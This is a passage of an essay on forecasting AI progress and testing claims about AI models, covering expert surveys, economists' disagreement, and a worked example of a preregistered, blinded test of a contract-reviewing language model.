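The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, without eight weeks of organised argument. New AI models are an obvious explanation, though we can't prove from the survey that they caused the change. Individual ratings also moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

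The same survey included a question about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. To calculate this, METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time each task takes a person, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

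In three weeks, the horizon had thus grown by most of what the median expert expected in eight months. If it then doubled every seven months, roughly its average pace from 2019 to 2025, it would reach nearly seven hours by the end of December, about twice the experts' forecast. METR's November update doesn't directly test this, because Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The exact figures are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the May result anywhere from 1.3 to 7.1 hours. But the experts were predicting the figure METR would publish, and that figure was already close to their forecast with more than seven months to go.

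### Economists who disagree about the effects

Experts can agree on how capable AI will become and still disagree about what will follow. To measure this, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what would happen to the American economy in each case (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). They also surveyed AI specialists, superforecasters and the public.

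The economists' median forecast for annual growth in the late 2020s was 2.5%, or 3.3% if AI progress was rapid. Karger and colleagues divided the variation in these forecasts into four parts.

| | Share of the variation in growth forecasts for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the effects of AI at a given level of progress | 78.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace of progress | 4.9% |
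| Disagreement about the effects at a given level of progress | 16.1% |
| Disagreement about the pace of progress | 0.3% |

Uncertainty made up more than 80% of the total, and nearly all of the disagreement was about effects. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had written that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

The pace of progress mattered little because economists' different probabilities of rapid progress had only a small effect on their overall growth forecasts. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of about 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If two economists at those cut-offs agreed that rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts would differ by only 0.13 points. Economists disagreed much more about how high growth would be under rapid progress, with the middle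 half of their forecasts running from 2.9% to 4.5%.

The result depends partly on how the researchers defined the scenarios. Two economists who both imagined "rapid progress" might have pictured different AI systems, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about AI. The calculation also combined the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides any disagreement over which is more likely. This probably matters little, because the middle half of the economists gave the slow scenario between 17% and 60%, and median growth was only 0.6 points lower in it than in the moderate one. Disagreement across that range would change their forecasts by about a quarter of a point.

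A bigger worry is that the experts who took part may not be representative. Only about 3% of those Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and less often cited than those invited. The researchers reweighted the answers by experience and continent, which changed the results little, but reweighting can't correct for experts who didn't take part because of their opinions about AI.

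The survey also separated forecasts from preferences. Of six policies, economists expected a government job guarantee to do the most to keep people in the labour force, yet only 13.7% supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. Their employment forecasts alone can't explain this low support, so they must have weighed something else, such as cost or their view of what governments should do.

### Why discussion moved so few people

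The participants in the adversarial collaboration worked hard and understood one another's arguments, which counts against stubbornness as the explanation for its result, though the institute doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. People who forecast AI also change their minds when they get new results. Cotra dropped a January forecast by early March after a single new measurement, while warning readers not to take the exact figure literally. But promising to change your mind is easier than doing it, and most of the collaboration's questions won't have answers until 2030.

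Social pressure may play some part. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is most likely because people would see a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of important new evidence. But they might also just follow their friends, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

The groups also had different, reasonable starting points. The skeptical participants noted that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. People with such different background beliefs can read the same evidence differently without being irrational. But the two estimates, 0.12% and 20%, are so far apart that at least one group's starting point was probably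 a poor basis for its estimate.

The best-supported explanation is the lack of a decisive near-term test, because the participants spent weeks looking for one and the best they found would close about 5% of the gap. People who disagree about what a model can do now don't have that excuse. If the managers agree on a definition, expect different results, run the test and still disagree as much as before, one of them has probably failed to update. They can find out which by comparing their new beliefs with the probabilities they wrote down.

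### What a non-expert can conclude from a split panel

The managers should ask a panel for probabilities instead of votes on whether a model will succeed. An even split doesn't imply a 50% probability, because some of the experts may be nearly certain and others barely leaning one way. If the managers can't tell which experts are better, the median is a reasonable starting point, but they should also consider the spread. In the drug forecast, the median was 25%, and a company that planned for exactly 25% would be ignoring the many experts who expected 10% or 50%.

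Experts who agree may also have learned from the same sources. If n experts' errors all have a correlation of r with one another, averaging their forecasts is only as accurate as averaging

n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent experts. With 11 experts and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 11 / 6, or fewer than two. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration came through referrals from its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community, so its members probably shared many assumptions. The nine superforecasters in the other group may have shared assumptions too.

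A good record on similar questions is a reason to give an expert more weight. By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters also did poorly on AI questions in the 2022 tournament. These results are a reason to raise a superforecaster's estimate of next year's benchmark scores, but not to believe whatever a chief executive promises. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate after eighteen months of it, and company leaders could see the work they were forecasting, while others couldn't.

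The experts on a panel can all be wrong at once. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath. In 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the fourth and hardest tier. A non-expert should therefore allow for at least as much uncertainty as the panel's range of forecasts implies.

Often the managers don't need to settle the disagreement. If the experts' estimates of the model's success rate on rotas run from 60% to 85%, and the hospital requires 95%, it should keep its present system whoever is right. One participant in the adversarial collaboration made a similar point about policy, saying that the response should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. If the estimates run from 85% to 99%, the disagreement affects the decision, and the hospital should spend its money on testing more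 rotas instead of consulting more experts.

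## A joint test for people who disagree

The hospital managers adopted their safeguards one at a time, but two people who disagree can use them all in a single test. Ana runs purchasing for a company with several hundred suppliers, and Ben is its lawyer. Ana wants a language model to check routine contracts for problem clauses, such as an automatic renewal or an unlimited promise to cover the supplier's losses. Ben thinks it will miss too many.

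### The claim and the forecasts

They count a contract as a success if the model flags every problem clause and raises at most two false alarms. They consider only three possible success rates to keep the arithmetic short.

| True success rate | Ana's prior | Ben's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 65% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 0.1 |

They also decide what the company would do in each case. At 80%, the model could do the first reading. At 65%, it could check contracts that a paralegal had already read. At 50%, Ben would rather not use it.

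They plan to test 100 contracts, and they work out in advance what each of them should believe after every possible score. By Bayes' rule, a person's new probability for a rate r, after s successes, is proportional to

prior × rˢ × (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁻ˢ

| Successes out of 100 | Rate Ana should then think most likely | Rate Ben should then think most likely |
|---|---|---|
| 56 or fewer | 50% | 50% |
| 57 to 59 | 65% | 50% |
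| 60 to 71 | 65% | 65% |
| 72 or 73 | 80% | 65% |
| 74 or more | 80% | 80% |

Although they start far apart, only five of the 101 possible scores would leave them favouring different rates. They both sign the table.

### The full checklist

| Step | Decision | What Ana and Ben choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | What counts as a success, and on which tasks? | Every problem clause flagged in a routine supplier contract, with at most two false alarms |
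| 2. Forecasts | What does each person expect, and what would change their mind? | The two tables above |
| 3. Sample | Which cases, how many, and who draws them? | A computer draws 100 at random from 600 past contracts known to contain a problem clause |
| 4. System | Which version, settings and prompts? | One named version and one attempt per contract, with Ana's prompt for a random 50 and Ben's for the rest |
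| 5. Human baseline | Which people, with what help? | Two paralegals who haven't seen the contracts take 50 each, with their usual checklist and an hour per contract |
| 6. Marking | Who marks, and what do they know? | Two outside lawyers list the problem clauses first, then mark all the answers by a written rubric without knowing who wrote them |
| 7. Unclear answers | Who decides? | A third outside lawyer, who doesn't know who wrote them either |
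| 8. Analysis | Which calculation, and which cases may they drop? | The formula above; they replace a contract only if the file won't open |
| 9. Changes | What if the plan has to change? | A colleague in finance keeps the signed plan, rules on disputes and dates every change |
| 10. Report | What will they publish whatever happens? | Every answer and mark, both final beliefs and all changes to the plan |

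### Twenty unclear answers

The model clearly succeeds on 58 contracts and clearly fails on 22. In the other 20, it flags the right clause but says only that the wording "may need attention". Ana would accept these answers because they direct the reader to the right clause, but Ben would reject them because a busy reader would ignore them.

If they had skipped step 7 and each marked the 20 unclear answers in their own favour, Ana would have counted 78 successes and Ben 58. If the third lawyer decides instead and accepts 10 of the 20, the score is 68.

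| Score | Probability if the rate is 50% | If it is 65% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 (Ana's marks) | Under 0.0001% | 0.17% | 8.5% |
| 58 (Ben's marks) | 2.2% | 2.8% | Under 0.0001% |
| 68 (blinded marks) | 0.011% | 6.98% | 0.158% |

We can calculate Ana's new beliefs from her own marks by multiplying each probability in the top row by her prior for that rate. The products are 0.7 × 8.5% = 5.95% for the 80% rate, 0.2 × 0.17% = 0.034% for the 65% rate, and almost zero for the 50% rate. The 80% rate makes up 5.95 / 5.984 of the total, so Ana ends about 99% sure of it. For Ben, the products are 0.7 × 2.2% = 1.54% for the 50% rate and 0.2 × 2.8% = 0.56% for the 65% rate, so he ends about 73% sure of the 50% rate. After reading the same 100 answers, each is more confident in the rate they already favoured.

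With the blinded marks, Ana puts 92.6% on the 65% rate and Ben puts 98.3% on it. Their priors now make little difference. The marks matter much more, as they can see by using each other's marks. With Ana's marks, Ben would be 96% sure of the 80% rate, and with Ben's marks, Ana would think the 65% rate most likely, at 72%. Both would have favoured 65% if the third lawyer had accepted any number of the unclear answers from two to 13, so their agreement didn't depend on an even split.

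*Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)*, by the philosopher Mayo (2025), connects joint tests of this kind with "severe testing", the idea that a claim is supported when it passes a test it would probably have failed if it were false. Ana's and Ben's starting rates both failed such a test. A model with a true rate of 80% would score 68 or lower only about three times in 1,000, and one with a true rate of 50% would score 68 or higher about twice in 10,000.

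The paralegals succeed on 72 contracts, including 17 where the model fails. The model succeeds on 13 where they fail, so it is four points behind. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 15 points worse to seven points better, so the test has settled the argument about the model's success rate but hasn't shown whether the model is worse than the paralegals. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five points would take about 460 contracts.

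### What the three rates hide

Ana and Ben gave no probability to any rate except 50%, 65% and 80%, so no result could have made them believe the rate was 70%. But 70% fits 68 successes slightly better than 65%. Their probabilities of 92.6% and 98.3% mean only that 65% is the best of the three options. Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 76%, which represents the uncertainty better.

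The formula also assumes that every contract is an independent try with the same chance of success. But the model may do better on short contracts than on long ones, where it may do badly, or better with one of the two prompts. If ten contracts came from one supplier's template, they are closer to one test than to ten. Finally, the formula assumes the marks are correct, although another panel of lawyers might have accepted 14 of the unclear answers.

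Their report therefore gives the model's score of 68 with its interval, the paralegals' score of 72, and the range from 58 to 78 that the unclear answers allow. It also gives the results for each prompt, the model's version, and the dates. They recommend using the model as a second reader.

### A version for one afternoon

Someone with four hours and no outside lawyers can still do most of this.

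1. Write down the claim, the rule for success and a probability, and email them to a colleague.
2. Number some recent cases and let a random-number generator pick 20.
3. Try the prompt on three other cases, then stop changing it.
4. Run each of the 20 cases once and save every answer.
5. Ask someone who doesn't know the forecast to mark the answers as a success, a failure or unclear.
6. Report the score twice, with the unclear answers as failures and then as successes, and give the model's version and the date.

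Testing 20 cases can correct a large error in someone's estimate of the success rate, but not a small one. If Ana and Ben had tested 20 contracts and agreed on 14 successes, the probability Ben gave to the 50% rate would have fallen from 70% to 36%. The probability Ana gave to the 80% rate would have fallen only from 70% to 67%, and the 95% interval for the success rate would have run from 48% to 85%.

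### How well the safeguards work in other fields

The strongest evidence for preregistration comes from Registered Reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Having a plan can't explain the whole difference, because the journals had also agreed not to reject papers for disappointing results. Researchers may also choose this format for ideas they are less sure of.

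Preregistration without that promise from a journal has a weaker record. van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The share of positive results was almost the same, 69% and 68%. But the preregistered studies were larger, with a median of 216 participants against 116. More of them also included a calculation of how many participants were needed, 55% compared with 23%. Careful researchers may be more likely to preregister, so preregistration may not have caused these differences.

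One reason for the weak results is that people don't keep to their plans. van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, compared 459 preregistrations with the published articles and found that 52% of the studies left out a planned hypothesis. Another reason is that plans can be too vague. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024) examined randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Registration alone made no detectable difference to p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant), but trials that also had a detailed analysis plan showed signs of less p-hacking. Ana and Ben should therefore take most care over the details that researchers tend to change later. According to van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, these are mainly the data collection procedure, the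 statistical model and the rules for excluding cases.

A much easier safeguard is to ask people to imagine the opposite result. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments on this, covering how people judged new evidence about social issues and how they checked their impressions of someone's personality. Telling people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Later attempts to reduce bias this way have had mixed results. Still, it takes Ben almost no effort to ask whether he would have accepted "may need attention" from a paralegal.

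Training may help too. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested a 40-minute training session on government risk analysts and students. Both groups showed less confirmation bias on a questionnaire afterwards. There was no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement could have come from answering similar questions twice.

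Most of the evidence on adversarial collaboration comes from participants' own reports. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had worked on 13 such projects. Most rated the research better than their usual work, none rated it worse, and 27 would do it again. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. All 29 came from projects that had reached publication or were close to it, so the sample leaves out people whose collaborations broke down. Participants recommended a neutral arbiter and a written agreement, which is why Ana and Ben gave their plan to a colleague in finance.

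### How well they work for AI

The evidence about AI itself mostly shows why evaluators need safeguards, not whether the safeguards work. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring in 2,430 ways, varying choices such as the model, the instructions, the questions and the treatment of extreme answers. Some combinations produced strong, human-like anchoring, some produced none, and some produced the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their results as proof that the effect was general.

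Vaccaro also says that preregistered studies of people tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Some comparisons find this, but the matched psychology studies show that preregistration doesn't reliably have that effect.

In predictive modelling, researchers train a program on some of their data and test it on the rest, which they are supposed to use only once. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) asked six PhD students to predict depression in teenagers from a survey. The students registered their plans on one form before training their programs and on another before testing them. One student later preferred a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one. When the researchers asked what they would do after a disappointing test, three of the six described going back to the test data, which would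 have made their final scores unreliable. So the forms restrained some choices, but not every student learned what the forms were for. With six students and no comparison group, the study can't show how much more accurate the results became.

In one language-model evaluation, the benchmark of Erdős problems, a fixed-budget rule changed the headline result by keeping Adamczewski and Bloom from counting Astra's extra solutions. The 2023 adversarial collaboration clarified a disagreement about AI but did little to settle it. A direct test of the whole protocol would give 40 teams the same question about a model, have a random half preregister, and compare every team's answer with the results of a much larger test that no team had seen.

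Some researchers doubt that such plans are worth the trouble when anyone can repeat an AI experiment for a dollar in 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs also make it easy to try hundreds of set-ups and publish only one. Rerunning the published set-up would confirm its result without revealing the others.

### If a new model comes out first

Ana and Ben need about three weeks, and the developer may release a new version in that time. Academic evaluators are slower still. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and used Epoch AI's capability index to measure how far the tested models were behind the best ones available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But they had to estimate most of the testing dates. In the 746 papers that stated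 the date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.52 points. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

Ana and Ben's claim is about one version of the model, so a new release doesn't make their result false. They should finish the test with the version they started with, since switching halfway would mix two success rates. Most of their work went into the list of problem clauses, the rubric and the paralegals' reviews. They can reuse all of it to test the next version, as long as they keep the contracts private and never use them to improve a prompt. That test will take a day for the model and a few days for the markers.

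A skeptic's result may also hold for the new release. Gringras and Salahshoor say they can't tell whether the best available model would have changed any particular paper's finding. Ana shouldn't assume that the next version will reach 80%, and Ben shouldn't assume that it will stay near 68%.

### If the criteria miss something important

Every contract in the sample contained a problem clause, so the test can't measure how many false alarms the model would raise on a contract without one. The rubric also penalizes a missed renewal date as much as a missed promise of unlimited liability, although unlimited liability could bankrupt the company.

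The choice of measure can determine how impressive a result looks. Hofman and colleagues describe an attempt to predict how often people would share social media posts. A program that predicted whether a post would get at least ten shares was right nearly 100% of the time, mostly because few posts get that many. A program that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation.

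*Keep your enemies close* argues that preregistration and similar rules can't stop researchers from choosing definitions that protect their own theory, so opponents should design the test together. Ben has good reason to notice if the rubric is too easy, and Ana if it is too hard, but neither has much reason to notice a problem they both overlook. Before signing, they should show the rubric to the purchasing clerk who will use the model, and list what the test leaves out. The markers can also record how much harm each failure would do. If an important gap turns up later, the score of 68 still answers the original question, but they will need a separate test to cover the gap.

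### If the loser explains the result away

The psychologist Kahneman wrote in *Adversarial Collaboration* that "people don't change their minds." None of the scholars who answered Isch and colleagues said that the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. Some of these collaborations may really have ended in a draw. But it is unlikely that all of these scholars did at least as well as their opponents, so some of them probably read the results in their own favour.

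After the test, Ben says that the contracts were unusually easy. He may be right, but he signed the sampling plan and the table of scores, so everyone can see that this is a new claim. He should say which contracts would be hard enough and what score he expects on them. The company still has 500 contracts in the pool, less any used for practice, and can use those to test his claim. Meanwhile, it can act on the result even if Ben doesn't accept it.

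### Leaving room for discovery

A strict plan could make people ignore an interesting finding because they hadn't planned to look for it. Vaccaro recommends reporting such findings but labelling them exploratory, meaning they suggest a hypothesis. A confirmatory test then checks the hypothesis on new data, with the prediction and the analysis fixed beforehand.

Ana and Ben keep the two separate by dividing the contracts. They use 30 to try out prompts, and can change anything they like at this stage. They never practise on the 100 test contracts, and they leave the remaining 470 unopened. They record how many prompts they tried, since otherwise someone could search for a favourable set-up, preregister only that one and call the result confirmatory. They can also plan changes in advance. For example, they might agree to draw the test from longer contracts if the model succeeds on more than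 27 of the 30 practice contracts.

While reading the failures, Ana notices that the model failed on 12 of the 25 contracts with an annex (48%) but only 20 of the other 75 (27%). Luck alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 20. But Ana also compared contracts by length, supplier, date and other features, 20 in all. If the comparisons were independent and none of the features mattered, luck would still produce at least one such gap about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

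The report lists the annexes as an exploratory finding. Ana then predicts in writing that the failure rate will be at least 15 percentage points higher for contracts with an annex than for those without, and the computer draws 60 new contracts of each kind. The version, prompts, rubric and markers stay the same. If the prediction holds, the company can send contracts with annexes to Ben. If it doesn't, Ana adds the failed prediction to the report.
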